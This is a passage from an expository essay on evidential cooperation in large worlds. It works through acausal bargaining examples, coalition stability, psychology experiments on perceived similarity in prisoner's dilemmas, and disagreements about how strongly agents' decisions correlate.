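The last two factors are how much each agent can provide for every unit they give up. In the example, the product is 0.5 × 0.5 × 1 × 5 = 1.25, so a deal exists. The result is the same whichever agent can adjust their contribution.

In the $1/$3 game, both ratios are 3, so the product of the two influences must exceed 1/9. The table shows what happens if Alice still pays $1 but Bob can pay any amount and Alice receives three times what he pays.

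| | Alice's influence | Bob's influence | Product, including the ratios | What Bob could pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Equal influence** | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.25 | $0.67 to $1.50 |
| **Unequal influence, same probabilities** | 0.59 | 0.30 | 1.59 | $0.57 to $0.90 |
| **Different priors** | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.45 | No amount works |

The second row uses the influences that Alice and Bob derived from one shared table of probabilities. Equal terms fail because Bob would expect to lose 10 cents by paying a dollar. If he pays about 69 cents instead, he and Alice each expect to gain about 21 cents.

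When two agents share their probabilities, the product of their influences is the square of their correlation coefficient. In this version of the game, a deal therefore exists whenever the coefficient is above 1/3. Unequal influences affect only the terms of the deal. Agents with different priors have no shared coefficient, so whether a deal exists depends on the product of two subjective estimates of influence, one from each agent.

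With influences of 0.5 and 0.1, Alice needs Bob to pay at least 67 cents, but he won't pay more than 30. Larger gains would let them agree. If every dollar paid became $5 for the other agent, the product would be 1.25, and both would accept a payment from Bob of between 40 and 50 cents.

Bob gets better terms than Alice in these deals because he sees less influence. If the influence Alice sees rose from 0.59 to 1 and Bob's stayed at 0.30, the payment that equalises their gains would fall from 69 cents to about 48. Finnveden compares this to a market, in which Alice's seeing influence over Bob is like her wanting to buy his goods, which strengthens his bargaining position. An agent who makes high estimates of correlations will therefore tend to get worse terms.

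These calculations assume that changing the terms doesn't change d. That may be false, since the 0.59 and 0.30 came from probabilities for a game in which each player paid a dollar. At a lower price, Bob might be more likely to pay regardless of what Alice does, or the two decisions might have less in common because the agents face different amounts. If both influences fell by a quarter, their product would drop from 0.18 to 0.10, which is less than 1/9, so no terms would work.

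### Many agents on each side

Finnveden's next example has larger gains but weaker influence. Alice wants as many paperclips as possible and lives where a paperclip costs $6 to make and a staple costs $1. Far away, Bob wants as many staples as possible and lives where they each cost $6. Alice can make six staples for every paperclip she gives up, and Bob can make one paperclip for every staple he gives up. Each estimates their influence on the other at only 0.1, so the product is 0.1 × 0.1 × 6 = 0.06, and no deal exists.

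Suppose the universe contains a million paperclip makers in Alice's situation and a million staple makers in Bob's. Alice estimates that she has an influence of 0.1 on each staple maker and 0.2 on each other paperclip maker, and Bob's estimates mirror hers. Under one possible deal, each paperclip maker gives up one paperclip to make six staples, and each staple maker gives up 2.5 staples to make 2.5 paperclips.

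If Alice follows this deal, she expects about 200,000 more paperclip makers to follow it, which means 200,000 fewer paperclips. She also expects about 100,000 more staple makers to follow it, which adds 250,000 paperclips, for a net gain of about 50,000. If Bob follows it, he expects to lose 500,000 staples through agents like himself and gain 600,000 through agents like Alice, for a net gain of 100,000.

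The deal works because the source of the loss has changed. With only two agents, Alice was certain to lose whatever she gave up, while her possible gain depended on an influence of only 0.1. In the large universe, her own paperclip hardly matters. Nearly all of the loss comes from other paperclip makers, and her influence on them is also well below 1.

Let w_A be the influence that a paperclip maker sees on each other paperclip maker, and w_B the corresponding figure for staple makers. The condition becomes

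[d(B|A) × d(A|B)] / [w_A × w_B] × (g_A / c_B) × (g_B / c_A) > 1.

In the example, this is 0.01 / 0.04 × 6 = 1.5. Finnveden notes that the same formula covers small groups if w_A and w_B are averages that include each agent's influence of 1 on her own act. With ten agents on each side, each average is 0.28 and the result is about 0.77, so there is no deal. A deal requires at least 18 agents on each side.

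The formula doesn't include group sizes because the terms of the agreement can compensate for them. If there were twice as many paperclip makers as staple makers, each staple maker would have to make four to six paperclips instead of two to three.

However, this requires the groups to agree about their sizes. Suppose each group thinks it is twice as large as the other. The paperclip makers then want at least four paperclips from each staple maker, but each staple maker will provide at most 1.5. Finnveden points out that such disagreements could arise naturally, because an agent may take her own existence as evidence that agents like her are common. The opposite mistake, in which each group overestimates the other, would make a deal easier.

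### Why relative influence matters more

One can rewrite the influences in the formula as the product of two ratios, d(B|A) / w_A for the paperclip makers and d(A|B) / w_B for the staple makers. Each ratio compares a group's influence on the other group with its influence on its own members. If a group halves both of its estimates, its expected gains and losses also halve, so the deal remains worthwhile.

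The two groups can therefore disagree widely about how strong correlations are in general. Suppose the paperclip makers keep their estimates of 0.1 and 0.2, while the staple makers estimate 0.01 and 0.02. The result is still 1.5, and the same terms work. Absolute influence matters only because the groups must be large enough for an agent's own sacrifice to be negligible.

A disagreement about relative influence is a bigger obstacle to a deal. If the staple makers thought their influence on paperclip makers was 0.05 but still put their influence on one another at 0.2, the result would be 0.75 and there would be no deal.

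Finnveden expects both ratios to be below 1 in most cases, because agents usually have more influence on those who are more similar to them. He allows for exceptions. For example, someone who follows EDT might believe that hardly any humans do but many AI systems will, and so think they have more influence on the average AI system than on the average human. He is fairly convinced that the product of the ratios should still be below 1 in any reasonable situation, but he hasn't worked out which conditions on the agents' beliefs would guarantee this.

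If he is right, the gains from helping other values have to make up the difference. DiGiovanni's suspicion that agents correlate much more with those who share their values would make both ratios small. If each were 0.1, the gain-to-loss ratios would have to multiply to more than 100. Two equally placed sides would each need to provide more than ten units for every unit they gave up. *Why I think ECL shouldn't make you update your cause prio* raises a different worry. The agents whose choices correlate with a given human's may either roughly share her values, which leaves her nobody to trade with, or have values she can hardly predict, so she doesn't know what to give them.

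Even when a deal exists, it may not be worth much. In one of Treutlein's models, two groups have equal resources, and each agent can spend on either group's values, with returns that grow with the square root of spending. Let p be an agent's probability that any other agent belongs to the other group. As p falls, agents spend less on the other group's values and expect less benefit from the other group's spending, so the gain falls roughly with the square of p. The best symmetric deal raises everyone's expected utility by about 41% at p = 1/2, but by only about 5% at p = 1/4. The gain shrinks more slowly if returns diminish faster, as with logarithmic returns. Treutlein argues that p can also reflect doubts about whether other agents are similar enough to cooperate.

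### Whom to benefit

With three agents, unequal influence also affects whom each one should help. In another of Finnveden's examples, Alice, Bob and Carol each have two buttons. Each button costs $1 to press and sends $3 to one of the other two agents. Alice sees influence on Bob, Bob sees influence on Carol, and Carol sees influence on Alice:

d(B|A) = d(C|B) = d(A|C) = 0.5.

The other three influences are zero. Finnveden's post prints d(C|A) in place of d(C|B), but his argument needs the values given here.

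Alice does better by sending money to the agent who influences her than to Bob, the agent she influences. If she sends it to Bob, she has evidence that he also sends his money to the agent he influences, which is Carol, rather than to Alice.

| Alice sends money to | Evidence that Bob sends money to | Alice's expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| **Bob** | Carol | −$1.00 |
| **Carol** | Alice | $0.50 |
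| **Both** | Carol and Alice | −$0.50 |

Bob and Carol can reason in the same way. Alice pays Carol, Carol pays Bob, and Bob pays Alice, so each helps the agent who believes they have influence over the helper. *Evidential cooperation in large worlds potential objections* reaches the same conclusion about three agents in a circle.

No two of these agents could make a deal alone, because in every pair one of the influences is zero. The circle works because each agent's contribution comes back to them through the other two. If all three can adjust their contributions, the two-agent derivation extends to the circle, and the product of the three influences and the three gain-to-cost ratios must be more than 1. Here it is 0.125 × 27, or about 3.4.

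The argument fails if the chain of influence is broken. Suppose Carol thought her choice had no influence on Alice's. She would then have no reason to pay Bob, so Bob would have no reason to pay Alice, and Alice would have no reason to pay Carol. Finnveden thinks that an agent has a reason to help those who see influence over her only if the links form a closed circle or continue along an infinite line of agents.

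### What counts as the same choice

In the $1/$3 game, Bob's paying obviously corresponds to Alice's paying. If Bob can instead transfer any amount, it is much less clear why Alice's paying $1 should be evidence that he transfers $2.33 in particular.

Finnveden's answer is to treat the choice of a decision procedure as the act. Alice looks for a joint policy, which assigns an act to every agent who is trying to decide what to do. The policy has to meet three conditions:

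- By her own estimates, following the policy must be better for Alice than just pursuing her own values.
- By each other agent's estimates, following it must be better for that agent too.
- It should be easy to coordinate on, for instance because it divides the gains fairly and no alternative would be better for everyone.

The argument for this procedure doesn't involve dollars, staples or Alice's particular situation, so agents in very different situations could find it equally persuasive. Alice's decision to use it could then be good evidence that Bob uses it too. Simpler resolutions might work the same way, such as being more inclined to promote the values of agents with whom one may be correlated.

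But a more abstract choice leaves more room for agents to act on it differently. In the example with the $2.33 transfer, suppose adopting the procedure leads Bob to make the transfer only 80% of the time, because his version sometimes gives a different answer. Alice's influence on the transfer itself is then 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. She expects to receive about 93 cents for her dollar, so the deal is no longer worthwhile.

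The agents may also disagree about what they would do without a deal. *Evidential cooperation in large worlds potential objections* describes an agent who can pay $1 to give you $10, while you can transfer any amount to them. If the agent doesn't pay, they can still give you $1 at no cost or leave you with nothing. The agent's cooperation is worth $9 to you if you assume you would get the $1 without a deal, and $10 if you assume you would get nothing. With influences of 0.5, the transfer that equalises your gains is $3.67 under the first assumption and $4 under the second. Either transfer would benefit both of you, but if there were less to gain, the disagreement could prevent a deal.

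Game theorists have proposed more hostile defaults. In a threat game, players choose what they will do if bargaining fails in order to get a better bargain. Treutlein gives an example in which this leaves one player with 2.5 units, although she would have had 3 if both had pursued their own interests. He suspects that threats matter even less in acausal cooperation than in ordinary bargaining, since nobody can make explicit threats, but he leaves the choice of default open.

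*Evidential cooperation in large worlds potential objections* mentions unpublished work arguing that agents' options differ so much that ECL is irrelevant. The paper itself holds that these differences reduce the value of cooperating but don't eliminate it, because very different agents could all make the same abstract commitment to benefit the combined values of those they cooperate with.

Making such a commitment may be harder than it sounds. Suppose Alice resolves today to help other agents' values, and next year she can do so by sacrificing some of what she values herself. If nothing binds her, she will have to decide again. Her decision then may be evidence about agents who face a similar concrete choice, but it may be only weak evidence about agents who were considering the abstract commitment. She could then lose the broad correlation that made the commitment attractive.

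Two agents' acts can also stop being analogous because their estimates differ. When Alice and Bob could check whether their algorithms were similar and pay only if they were, Alice expected to gain 5 cents and Bob 25. If checking costs 10 cents, only Bob has a reason to do it. Finnveden thinks it would then be wrong to treat one agent's checking as the counterpart of the other's. So when terms suit only one agent, that agent also has weaker evidence that the other will accept them.

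### Knowing the other agent's estimate

Alice needs Bob's estimate as well as her own to find acceptable terms. Finnveden's calculation for large groups assumes that all the estimates, gains and losses are common knowledge. He is optimistic that cooperation could survive some variation and uncertainty, but asks whether the procedure still works when everyone is making wild guesses about one another's beliefs.

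People can miss a deal that would benefit them both if they guess each other's estimates wrongly. Suppose Alice estimates the influence at 0.59 and Bob at 0.30, and each assumes the other's estimate matches their own. Alice concludes that equal terms suit them both, and pays a dollar. Bob calculates 0.3 × 0.3 × 9 = 0.81, concludes that no deal is possible, and refuses. Alice loses her dollar, although both would have gained if Bob had paid 69 cents.

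Precise knowledge of each other's estimates causes a different problem. If Alice can infer Bob's choice from his estimate, she has no influence on him. The estimates that determine the terms must therefore be those the agents hold before either decides whether to use the procedure, and each must remain unsure whether the other will use it. Two agents who know each other's beliefs in such detail may not be able to remain unsure about that.

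### Leaving out a third agent

Finnveden's procedure compares cooperating with everyone to cooperating with no one, but an agent might prefer an agreement that includes only some of the others. He illustrates this with a game for three players, whom we can again call Alice, Bob and Carol.

- Alice can press a button that takes $1 each from her and Carol and gives Bob $3.
- Bob can press a button that takes $1 each from him and Carol and gives Alice $3.
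- Carol can press a button that takes $1 from her and gives Alice and Bob $1 each.
- Anyone can also send money to anyone else.

| | Alice | Bob | Carol | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Nobody presses** | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| **Alice and Bob press** | $2 | $2 | −$2 | $2 |
| **All three press** | $3 | $3 | −$3 | $3 |

If all three press and Alice and Bob each send Carol $2, everyone ends up with $1. This meets the conditions of Finnveden's procedure, since everyone does better than if nobody cooperated. But Alice can reason that if she cooperates with Bob and ignores Carol, Bob will probably do the same, and each of them will get $2. A three-way deal that matched that and left Carol no worse off than at the start would need a total of at least $4, but the three can produce at most $3. Finnveden thinks Alice and Bob are more likely to leave Carol out.

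Treutlein analyses the same problem using the core, which is the set of outcomes where no group of players could all do better by making a separate agreement. In one of his games, each of three players can get 3 units alone. The first two can benefit everyone, but the third can do very little for the others. The Nash bargaining solution gives the first two players 4.33 units each and the third 5.67. This solution is unstable because the first two can get 5 each by cooperating only with each other. There is a stable outcome where they get 5 each and the third player keeps her 3.

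In another of his games, excluding the third player also harms her. If all three pursue their own values, the first two players get 5 units each and the third gets 15, because she benefits from what the others do for themselves. If the first two cooperate, they get 8 each and she gets 5. No stable agreement gives her the 15 she would have had without cooperation.

Treutlein proves that a stable outcome always exists if two conditions hold. Each player's utility must be a sum of separate contributions from all the players, and any group that splits off must expect the others to respond with whichever efficient compromise is worst for it. That expectation discourages groups from splitting off. If the players left out would pursue their own values instead, the game just described has no stable outcome. Even with that expectation, a stable outcome may leave someone worse off than if nobody had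 cooperated. He therefore suggests measuring each player's gain from a lower starting point, the best she can get if the others cooperate in the way that is worst for her. In that game, the third player's starting point falls from 15 to 5. In Finnveden's game, Carol's falls from $0 to −$2.

Carol could still improve on −$2 through a deal. If all three press the button and Alice and Bob each send her 75 cents, she ends up with −$1.50 and they get $2.25 each. Finnveden suggests that Carol might accept something like this if she took her own help as evidence that the others would compensate her, but he doesn't know how to build that reasoning into a general procedure or whether her belief would be reasonable. The belief would also have to be strong. Pressing costs Carol $1 and brings her at most $1.50, so she would need an influence above 2/3 on Alice and Bob. Each of them would pay 75 cents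 for a $1 benefit, so they would need an influence above 3/4 on her.

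## How far people's estimates differ in practice

All the estimates of d so far have been hypothetical. Psychologists have collected something close to real estimates by asking people how similar they are to a stranger they are playing in a prisoner's dilemma.

### Fischer's similarity threshold

In 2009 the psychologist Ilan Fischer proposed that people cooperate in a one-shot game when they consider the other player similar enough. He calls the theory subjective expected relative similarity. It uses the four payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma:

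- T, the temptation, is what you get if you defect and the other player cooperates.
- R, the reward, is what each player gets if both cooperate.
- P, the punishment, is what each gets if both defect.
- S, the sucker's payoff, is what you get if you cooperate and the other player defects.

Let p be your probability that the other player makes the same choice as you. If you cooperate, you get R with probability p and S otherwise. If you defect, you get P with probability p and T otherwise. Cooperating has the higher expected value if

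p > (T − S) / (T − S + R − P).

In the $1/$3 game, T is 3, R is 2, P is 0 and S is −1, so the threshold is 4/6, or 2/3. The rule uses the same p whether Alice pays or refuses, so Bob pays with probability p if she pays and 1 − p if she refuses. This makes d equal to 2p − 1, which is 1/3 when p is 2/3. Lewis's average gave the same threshold.

The rule can go wrong if p is only the overall chance of a match. Alice and Bob may be very likely to match even though d is zero, as two unrelated programs would be if both usually pay. Under EDT, Alice should then refuse. People who say that a stranger is like them may not be distinguishing the overall chance of a match from d.

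Fischer's theory allows two players to judge their similarity to each other differently, so one may cooperate while the other defects.

### Experiments on perceived similarity

Fischer and Savranevski (2023), in *The effect of similarity perceptions on human cooperation and confrontation*, tested the theory on 504 students. Students worked in pairs, first sitting side by side and guessing whether each of 12 sequences of symbols came from a tossed coin or a basketball player's shots. For the last six, they could see each other's answers. They then went to separate cubicles and played one round of a single game for money. After choosing a move, but before learning their partner's, they rated how similar their partner's thinking was to their own.

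There were eight games, including two versions of the prisoner's dilemma. The column for d assumes that a match is equally likely for either act.

| | T | R | P | S | Threshold for p | Threshold for d | Players who cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Easier version** | 20 | 16 | 4 | 1 | 0.61 | 0.23 | 73.6% |
| **Harder version** | 20 | 16 | 12 | 1 | 0.83 | 0.65 | 43.5% |

Across the two versions, 64.5% of players who rated their partner in the upper half of the similarity scale cooperated, compared with 46.8% of those who rated their partner in the lower half, a difference that only just reached statistical significance. The gap was larger in the game of chicken, where both players do worst if neither gives way, with 77.5% cooperating compared with 51.1%.

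Students' ratings of how similar their partner was to them varied a lot, even though the group was homogeneous. They ranged from very different to very alike, with an average of 6.0 on a scale from 0 to 10. Pairs with more matching guesses tended to give higher ratings, but the correlation was 0.37, so the matches account for about 14% of the variation. The rest came from other impressions of the partner or from what each student already believed about people in general.

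These ratings are not estimates of d, because the scale had no numbers and asked about thought processes rather than the coming choice. If we read the ratings as probabilities of a match, many players broke Fischer's rule. The rule's threshold is above 0.5 in every prisoner's dilemma, so players who used the lower half of the scale should have defected, but nearly half of them cooperated. Fischer and Savranevski assume only that people who give higher ratings also consider a match more likely.

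In earlier experiments, researchers influenced how similar the players thought they were. One involved 215 undergraduates and games with thresholds of 0.63 and 0.80.

| | Cooperated, low similarity | Cooperated, high similarity |
|---|---|---|
| **Threshold 0.63** | 33% | 59% |
| **Threshold 0.80** | 25% | 34% |

*The Role of Perceived Similarity in Social Dilemmas* (2015), a University of Delaware thesis, points out that under Fischer's theory, the effect of similarity should also depend on the threshold. Here similarity added 26 percentage points in the easier game and 9 in the harder one. In another experiment, it added more in the harder game (from 40% to 70%) than in the easier one (from 67% to 80%). Both patterns are compatible with the theory, because greater similarity should change the choices only of people whose estimate crosses the threshold. But predicting which pattern will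 appear would require knowing the estimates.

People also respond to much weaker evidence of similarity. Koch, Dorrough and colleagues recruited 583 members of 30 social groups in the United States, including Muslims, Democrats and the upper class. Each played a one-off prisoner's dilemma with a member of every group, knowing only that the partner belonged to that group. Players expected more cooperation, and cooperated more themselves, the more similar they thought the partner's group was to their own in socioeconomic success or in how conservative or progressive it was.

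### Reciprocity, liking and norms

People could behave in all these ways because they like to return a favour, without treating their own choice as evidence. Suppose Alice values returning a partner's cooperation as much as 6 extra points, and thinks that her choice tells her nothing about his. In the easier version of the game in the 2023 experiment, if he cooperates, cooperating is then worth 22 to her and defecting 20. If he defects, she loses 3 points by cooperating. She therefore cooperates if she thinks he is more than 60% likely to do so. In the harder version, she loses 11 points by cooperating with a defector, so she needs to be about 85% sure. These figures are almost the same as Fischer's 0.61 and 0.83, although Alice's d is zero.

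The finding that similarity raises expected cooperation fits this explanation at least as well as Fischer's, because a player's d can't be inferred from her overall expectation.

Similarity may also make people like each other. If Alice values a dollar for Bob at more than a third of a dollar for herself, she has a reason to pay in the $1/$3 game even if d is zero. The threshold for influence is also a third, so we cannot tell from her payment which threshold she passed.

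Norms also affect how often people cooperate. Varda Liberman, Steven Samuels and Lee Ross found that people cooperated about twice as often when the experimenters called the same prisoner's dilemma the "Community Game" instead of the "Wall Street Game". The name changes neither the payoffs nor how alike the players are. The "Community" name may lead each player to expect more cooperation from the other, whatever she does herself, which would leave d unchanged.

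### When players know the other's move

If reciprocity or liking were the main reason to cooperate, people should cooperate most when they know the other player has cooperated. Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky tested this in 1992. They had 80 Princeton undergraduates play a series of one-off games, each with a new partner, and sometimes revealed the partner's move before the students chose.

| What the player knew | Cooperated |
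|---|---|
| **The partner had defected** | 3% |
| **The partner had cooperated** | 16% |
| **Nothing about the partner's move** | 37% |

Reciprocity may explain why cooperation rose from 3% among players who learned that the other player had defected to 16% among those who learned that the other had cooperated. It doesn't explain why 37% cooperated when they didn't know the other's choice. If these uninformed players had chosen as they would have after learning it, between 3% and 16% of them would have cooperated.

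An evidential reasoner would behave in roughly this way. Once Alice knows Bob's move, d is zero, so she defects whether or not he cooperated. While she doesn't know his move, her own choice may still be evidence about it. Shafir and Tversky instead proposed that people often fail to think through each possibility in turn when they don't know which one holds. They also suggested that some players engage in "quasi-magical thinking", acting as if they could influence a partner's choice without really believing it. Such players are hard to distinguish from followers of EDT by their behavior alone. Most players defected even when they didn't know their partner's move.

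### Social projection

People tend to expect others to do what they do themselves, which psychologists call social projection. Joachim Krueger and colleagues argue that this tendency can lead people to cooperate. Someone who expects her partner to match her is in effect comparing mutual cooperation with mutual defection, and the first is better.

If Alice treats herself as an ordinary member of a population, she can calculate how much evidence her own choice provides. Suppose she starts by considering every share of payers, from 0% to 100%, equally likely. By the rule used earlier for matching pairs, (s + 1)/(n + 2), one observed payment raises the probability that the next person pays to 2/3, and one refusal lowers it to 1/3. If she counts her own choice as the observation, her d is 1/3, and she is indifferent between paying and refusing in the $1/$3 game.

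The value of d falls quickly once Alice has seen other people choose. After n observations of others, her own choice counts as one more, and d = 1/(n + 3). One earlier observation reduces d to 1/4, and ten reduce it to about 0.08. So this simple kind of projection rarely gives anyone with experience of other people a reason to cooperate. Alice needs a reason to think that Bob is more like her than the people she has already observed are.

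Projection also raises the possibility that people choose first and infer similarity afterwards. The students in the 2023 experiment gave their ratings after they had chosen, so someone who had just cooperated may have rated her partner as similar to feel that she had chosen sensibly. This can't fully explain the ratings, because they were correlated with the matching guesses, which came before the choice. The experiments that influenced similarity beforehand avoid the problem, but they can't rule out that the players just liked each other more.

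An experimenter could measure d more directly by asking each player, before the game, how likely the partner is to cooperate if the player cooperates and if the player defects. She could then reveal the partner's move to half the players. If players' estimates of d predicted cooperation only in the uninformed half, liking and reciprocity would be poor explanations of the link.

### The dispute over agents with different values

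Nobody can run such experiments on distant agents in a large universe, but writers on ECL still have to estimate how strongly their choices correlate with those of agents who have different values. The size of this correlation relative to the correlation among agents who share their values matters most, as with the groups of paperclip and staple makers.

Supporters of ECL use a toy model to illustrate this. There are a million agents, and 10,000 of them, including you, share your values. Each agent can either take $1 for her own values or have $3 divided equally among the values of all million. You have an influence of 0.002 on each agent who shares your values. If you take the $1, you expect your values to gain about $21, nearly all of it from other agents with your values who do the same. The table shows what you expect your values to gain if you choose the $3 option instead.

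| Influence on each agent with different values | Expected gain from sharing | Expected gain from taking |
|---|---|---|
| **0.001** | $30 | $21 |
| **0.0005** | $15 | $21 |
| **0.0002** | $7 | $21 |

The supporters use 0.001 for influence outside your own group, which is half the figure for influence within it. Sharing stops being worthwhile below about 0.0007, roughly a third of the within-group figure. They describe the ratio of outside to within-group influence as highly contested. One of them believes it is high enough for cooperation but presents this only as a personal view.

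Supporters of a high ratio argue that good reasoning tends to converge. If there is one correct way to reason, capable agents should find it whatever they value. If there isn't, the agents who succeed will still tend to reason in similarly effective ways. Oesterheld's original argument likewise relied on similar decision procedures, which agents with very different goals may share. But supporters accept that your reasoning about acausal cooperation is probably evidence only about agents who also reason about it, so even close similarity in other respects may not be enough.

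DiGiovanni expects the ratio to be low and offers a model of decision-making to support this. He concludes that ECL may give no practical guidance to humans and early AI systems, and probably none to advanced superintelligences either. The essay is dated December 2025, but he wrote it in 2023, and an earlier version was public in 2024. He later said in an introductory note that he thought it basically held up.

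Jim Buhler wrote *Why I think ECL shouldn't make you update your cause prio* in June 2023 but posted it only after DiGiovanni's essay had appeared. He thinks DiGiovanni's essay makes the same case better, and he warns that his own text is more confident than he was and may not match his current views. DiGiovanni had commented on Buhler's draft, so their agreement shouldn't count as two independent estimates.

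Buhler argues in three steps:

1. If two agents' decisions are correlated, the most likely reason is a shared origin, such as similar genes, experiences or design.
2. A shared origin that makes them decide alike probably also gives them similar values.
3. So the agents who correlate with Alice are not a representative sample of all the agents willing to cooperate acausally. Their values will tend to be close to hers.

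He supports the first step with a comparison from biology. Animals that look and behave alike usually have a common ancestor, and unrelated species only occasionally evolve the same features. He thinks correlated decisions are even less likely to arise by coincidence. Both agents must accept a decision theory that allows acausal cooperation, process information in similar ways, and have seen compatible evidence. He asks whether Alice after lunch is more likely to correlate with Alice before lunch or with a random stranger elsewhere who accepts the same theory.

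Most people would pick Alice before lunch. But ECL requires comparing everyone who shares Alice's values with everyone who doesn't, and few of those who share her values may be much like her earlier self. Suppose she has an influence of 0.9 on near copies and 0.001 on everyone else, whatever their values. If ten of the 10,000 agents with her values are near copies, her average influence on the group is about 0.002, and sharing remains worthwhile in the toy model. If a hundred are, the average is about 0.01, and she should take the dollar. Both sides could accept Buhler's first two steps and still disagree, because nobody knows how common near copies are.

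Buhler also emphasises that correlation is fragile, because people update their beliefs differently depending on their mood or on who is talking to them. Even one person's estimate can change from day to day. Buhler admits that on an unambitious day he would just assume that his decision was uncorrelated with anyone else's and defect.

This fragility doesn't by itself support his conclusion, because it also weakens Alice's correlation with agents who share her values. If her influence on each of the hundred near copies fell from 0.9 to 0.1, her average influence on the group would drop back to about 0.002, and sharing would again be worthwhile. Fragility counts against sharing only if it reduces correlations with strangers at least as much.

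Buhler assumes for simplicity that whether two decisions are correlated is an objective fact. He calls this assumption controversial but expects his conclusions to hold without it. The practical advice may still hold, since Alice can be as unsure of her own conditional probabilities as of an objective fact. But the comparison with animals concerns how often correlated agents have a common origin. If d is only a credence, two people could agree on all those frequencies and still weigh a shared origin differently in their estimates.

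### Acting on a range of estimates

Someone who has read both sides may be unable to settle on a number. Suppose Alice can say only that her d is between 0.1 and 0.5. Paying then changes her expected value by between −$0.70 and $0.50. EDT as defined so far doesn't apply, because it requires a single probability for each outcome.

Some philosophers think she need not choose one. They represent her beliefs by the set of all probability distributions she considers reasonable, sometimes called her representor, so her credence is imprecise. If she were instead uncertain between values and gave each a weight, the weighted average would give her a single d again.

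If d is above 1/3 under every distribution in the set, Alice should pay, and if it is below 1/3 under every distribution, she should refuse. If it is above 1/3 under some and below under others, she needs a further rule. One popular rule, maximality, permits any act unless some alternative is better under every distribution in the set, so it allows Alice either to pay or to refuse.

Critics object that maximality permits almost anything when the sets are wide enough. DiGiovanni replies that this is true only if the rule applies to an act's total consequences and nothing else counts, and that we can still reject obviously evil acts on other grounds. This won't help Alice much, because neither keeping her dollar nor sending it is wrong on such grounds.

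Other rules give her an answer. To apply them, we also assume that, averaged over her two acts, she thinks Bob is as likely to pay as to refuse, as in the first examples of the $1/$3 game.

| | Value of paying | Value of refusing |
|---|---|---|
| **d = 0.1** | $0.65 | $1.35 |
| **d = 0.5** | $1.25 | $0.75 |

- If she chooses the act with the better worst case, she refuses, because $0.75 is more than $0.65.
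- If she minimises the most she could lose by choosing wrongly, she also refuses. Paying could cost her $0.70 compared with refusing, while refusing could cost her $0.50 compared with paying.
- If she uses the midpoint of her range, she has a d of 0.3 and refuses again.

If her range were 0.2 to 0.5, Alice should pay under all three rules. The rules always agree in this example because each depends only on whether the midpoint is above 1/3. Alice probably has no better reason to start her range at 0.1 instead of 0.2 than she had for choosing a single number.

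DiGiovanni argues that, without further assumptions, we can't decide which beliefs to adopt by looking at which have worked best. Past success, for example, supports a way of forming beliefs only if we assume that it predicts future success.

Imprecision matters less if it affects both groups alike, because relative influence matters more than absolute influence. Suppose Alice has no idea how strong correlations are, but is confident that her influence on agents with different values is half her influence on agents who share hers. In the toy model, she should then share unless both influences are so small that her own dollar is a significant part of the total. Her two estimates each cover a wide range, but the set contains only pairs in which one is half the other. If she considered every combination of estimates from the two ranges, she would lose this information and might wrongly conclude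 that either act was permissible.

Maximality creates a further problem for acausal cooperation. If it permits both acts, Alice has to choose between them some other way. If she tosses a coin, her d becomes zero, as with a private randomising device, so she has a clear reason to refuse however the coin lands. If she follows a general policy, such as helping when in doubt, her choice may be evidence that Bob adopts the same policy. But then d depends on how likely he is to break the tie as she does, and her original range for d may not include the new value.

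## Ways to settle or bypass a disagreement about correlation

When Alice and Bob disagree about d, or Alice can't settle on a value herself, the obvious remedy is to gather more evidence. Finnveden asks which evidence an EDT agent would seek, and he finds his own answer puzzling.

### Evidence about influence

Finnveden returns to the circle in which Alice sees herself as having an influence of 0.5 on Bob, Bob sees himself as having the same influence on Carol, and Carol on Alice. Each agent can pay $1 to send $3 to either of the others, and Alice does best by sending money to Carol. Finnveden adds three buttons that cost 10 cents each to press. Button a reveals whether Alice's influence on Bob is 1 or 0, button b does the same for Bob's influence on Carol, and button c for Carol's influence on Alice. Each button is equally likely to reveal 1 or 0, independently of the others. The agents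 choose policies in advance that specify which buttons to press and whom to send money to after each possible result.

| Alice's policy | Expects to receive | Expects to spend | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Pay Carol without checking** | $1.50 | $1.00 | $0.50 |
| **Press a, and pay only if Alice has influence on Bob** | $0.75 | $0.60 | $0.15 |
| **Press c, and pay only if Carol has influence on Alice** | $1.50 | $0.60 | $0.90 |

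The second policy saves Alice 50 cents on average, but if she has influence on Bob, it halves what she expects to receive, because he then follows the matching policy and pays her only if he has influence on Carol. This loss is easy to miss because influence on Bob is Alice's only reason to pay anyone, which makes the policy look sensible.

Under the third policy, Bob's matching rule is to pay Alice only if she has influence on him. If she does, he finds that out and pays, and if she doesn't, her policy would not have affected his anyway. She therefore expects to receive as much as she would without checking, while spending less. Checking her own influence as well would cut her gain to 30 cents.

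So Alice should investigate who influences her rather than whom she influences. In Finnveden's market comparison, sellers benefit from knowing who values their goods most. If a buyer learns that she values a seller's goods more than she thought, the seller's bargaining position improves, and Finnveden sees no reason for Alice to spend resources on information that only shifts bargaining power. Still, the result seems to recommend going with one's first instinct about one's own influence and never thinking about it again, and he doubts that this is quite right.

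The result is less strange when a single fact determines both influences. In the earlier case, Alice and Bob could check whether their algorithms were similar, with influences of 0.5 if so and 0.1 if not. If both now think similarity is 80% likely, paying without checking in the $1/$3 game is worth 0.8 × $0.50 − 0.2 × $0.70 = $0.26 more than refusing. Checking first and paying only if the algorithms are similar is worth 0.8 × $0.50 = $0.40 more than refusing, minus the cost of the check. Both should therefore check if it costs less than 14 cents.

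Evidence can settle a disagreement in this way only if the agents agree on what it would imply about d. If Alice thinks that similar algorithms make d 0.5 and Bob thinks they make it 0.1, confirming that the algorithms are similar will not reduce their disagreement. Finnveden stipulates what his buttons reveal, and nobody knows how to build a button that reveals the right way to derive d from two known programs.

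Gathering evidence has the advantage that Alice can do it without contacting or observing Bob, by studying how programs like his usually decide. But her $0.90 also depends on Bob having a similar source of evidence and using it in the matching way.

### Why Alice must ignore her own choice

Some evidence, most importantly Alice's own decision, eliminates the influence she is trying to measure. Suppose Carol's probabilities make Alice 75% likely to pay if Carol pays and 25% likely if Carol refuses. If Alice conditions these probabilities on her own decision to pay, both become 100%, so Carol seems to have no influence on her. If all three agents reasoned this way, none of them would help the others.

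Finnveden's "no prediction" assumption picks out evidence that is safe to use. It holds that, by Carol's probabilities, nothing Alice observes depends on what Carol does, except for Alice's own choice and its effects. Let x be Carol's paying, y her refusing, x′ Alice's paying, and e any result that Alice might observe. Then

P(e|x) = P(e|y) = P(e).

Carol's influence after the evidence, averaged over the possible results, is

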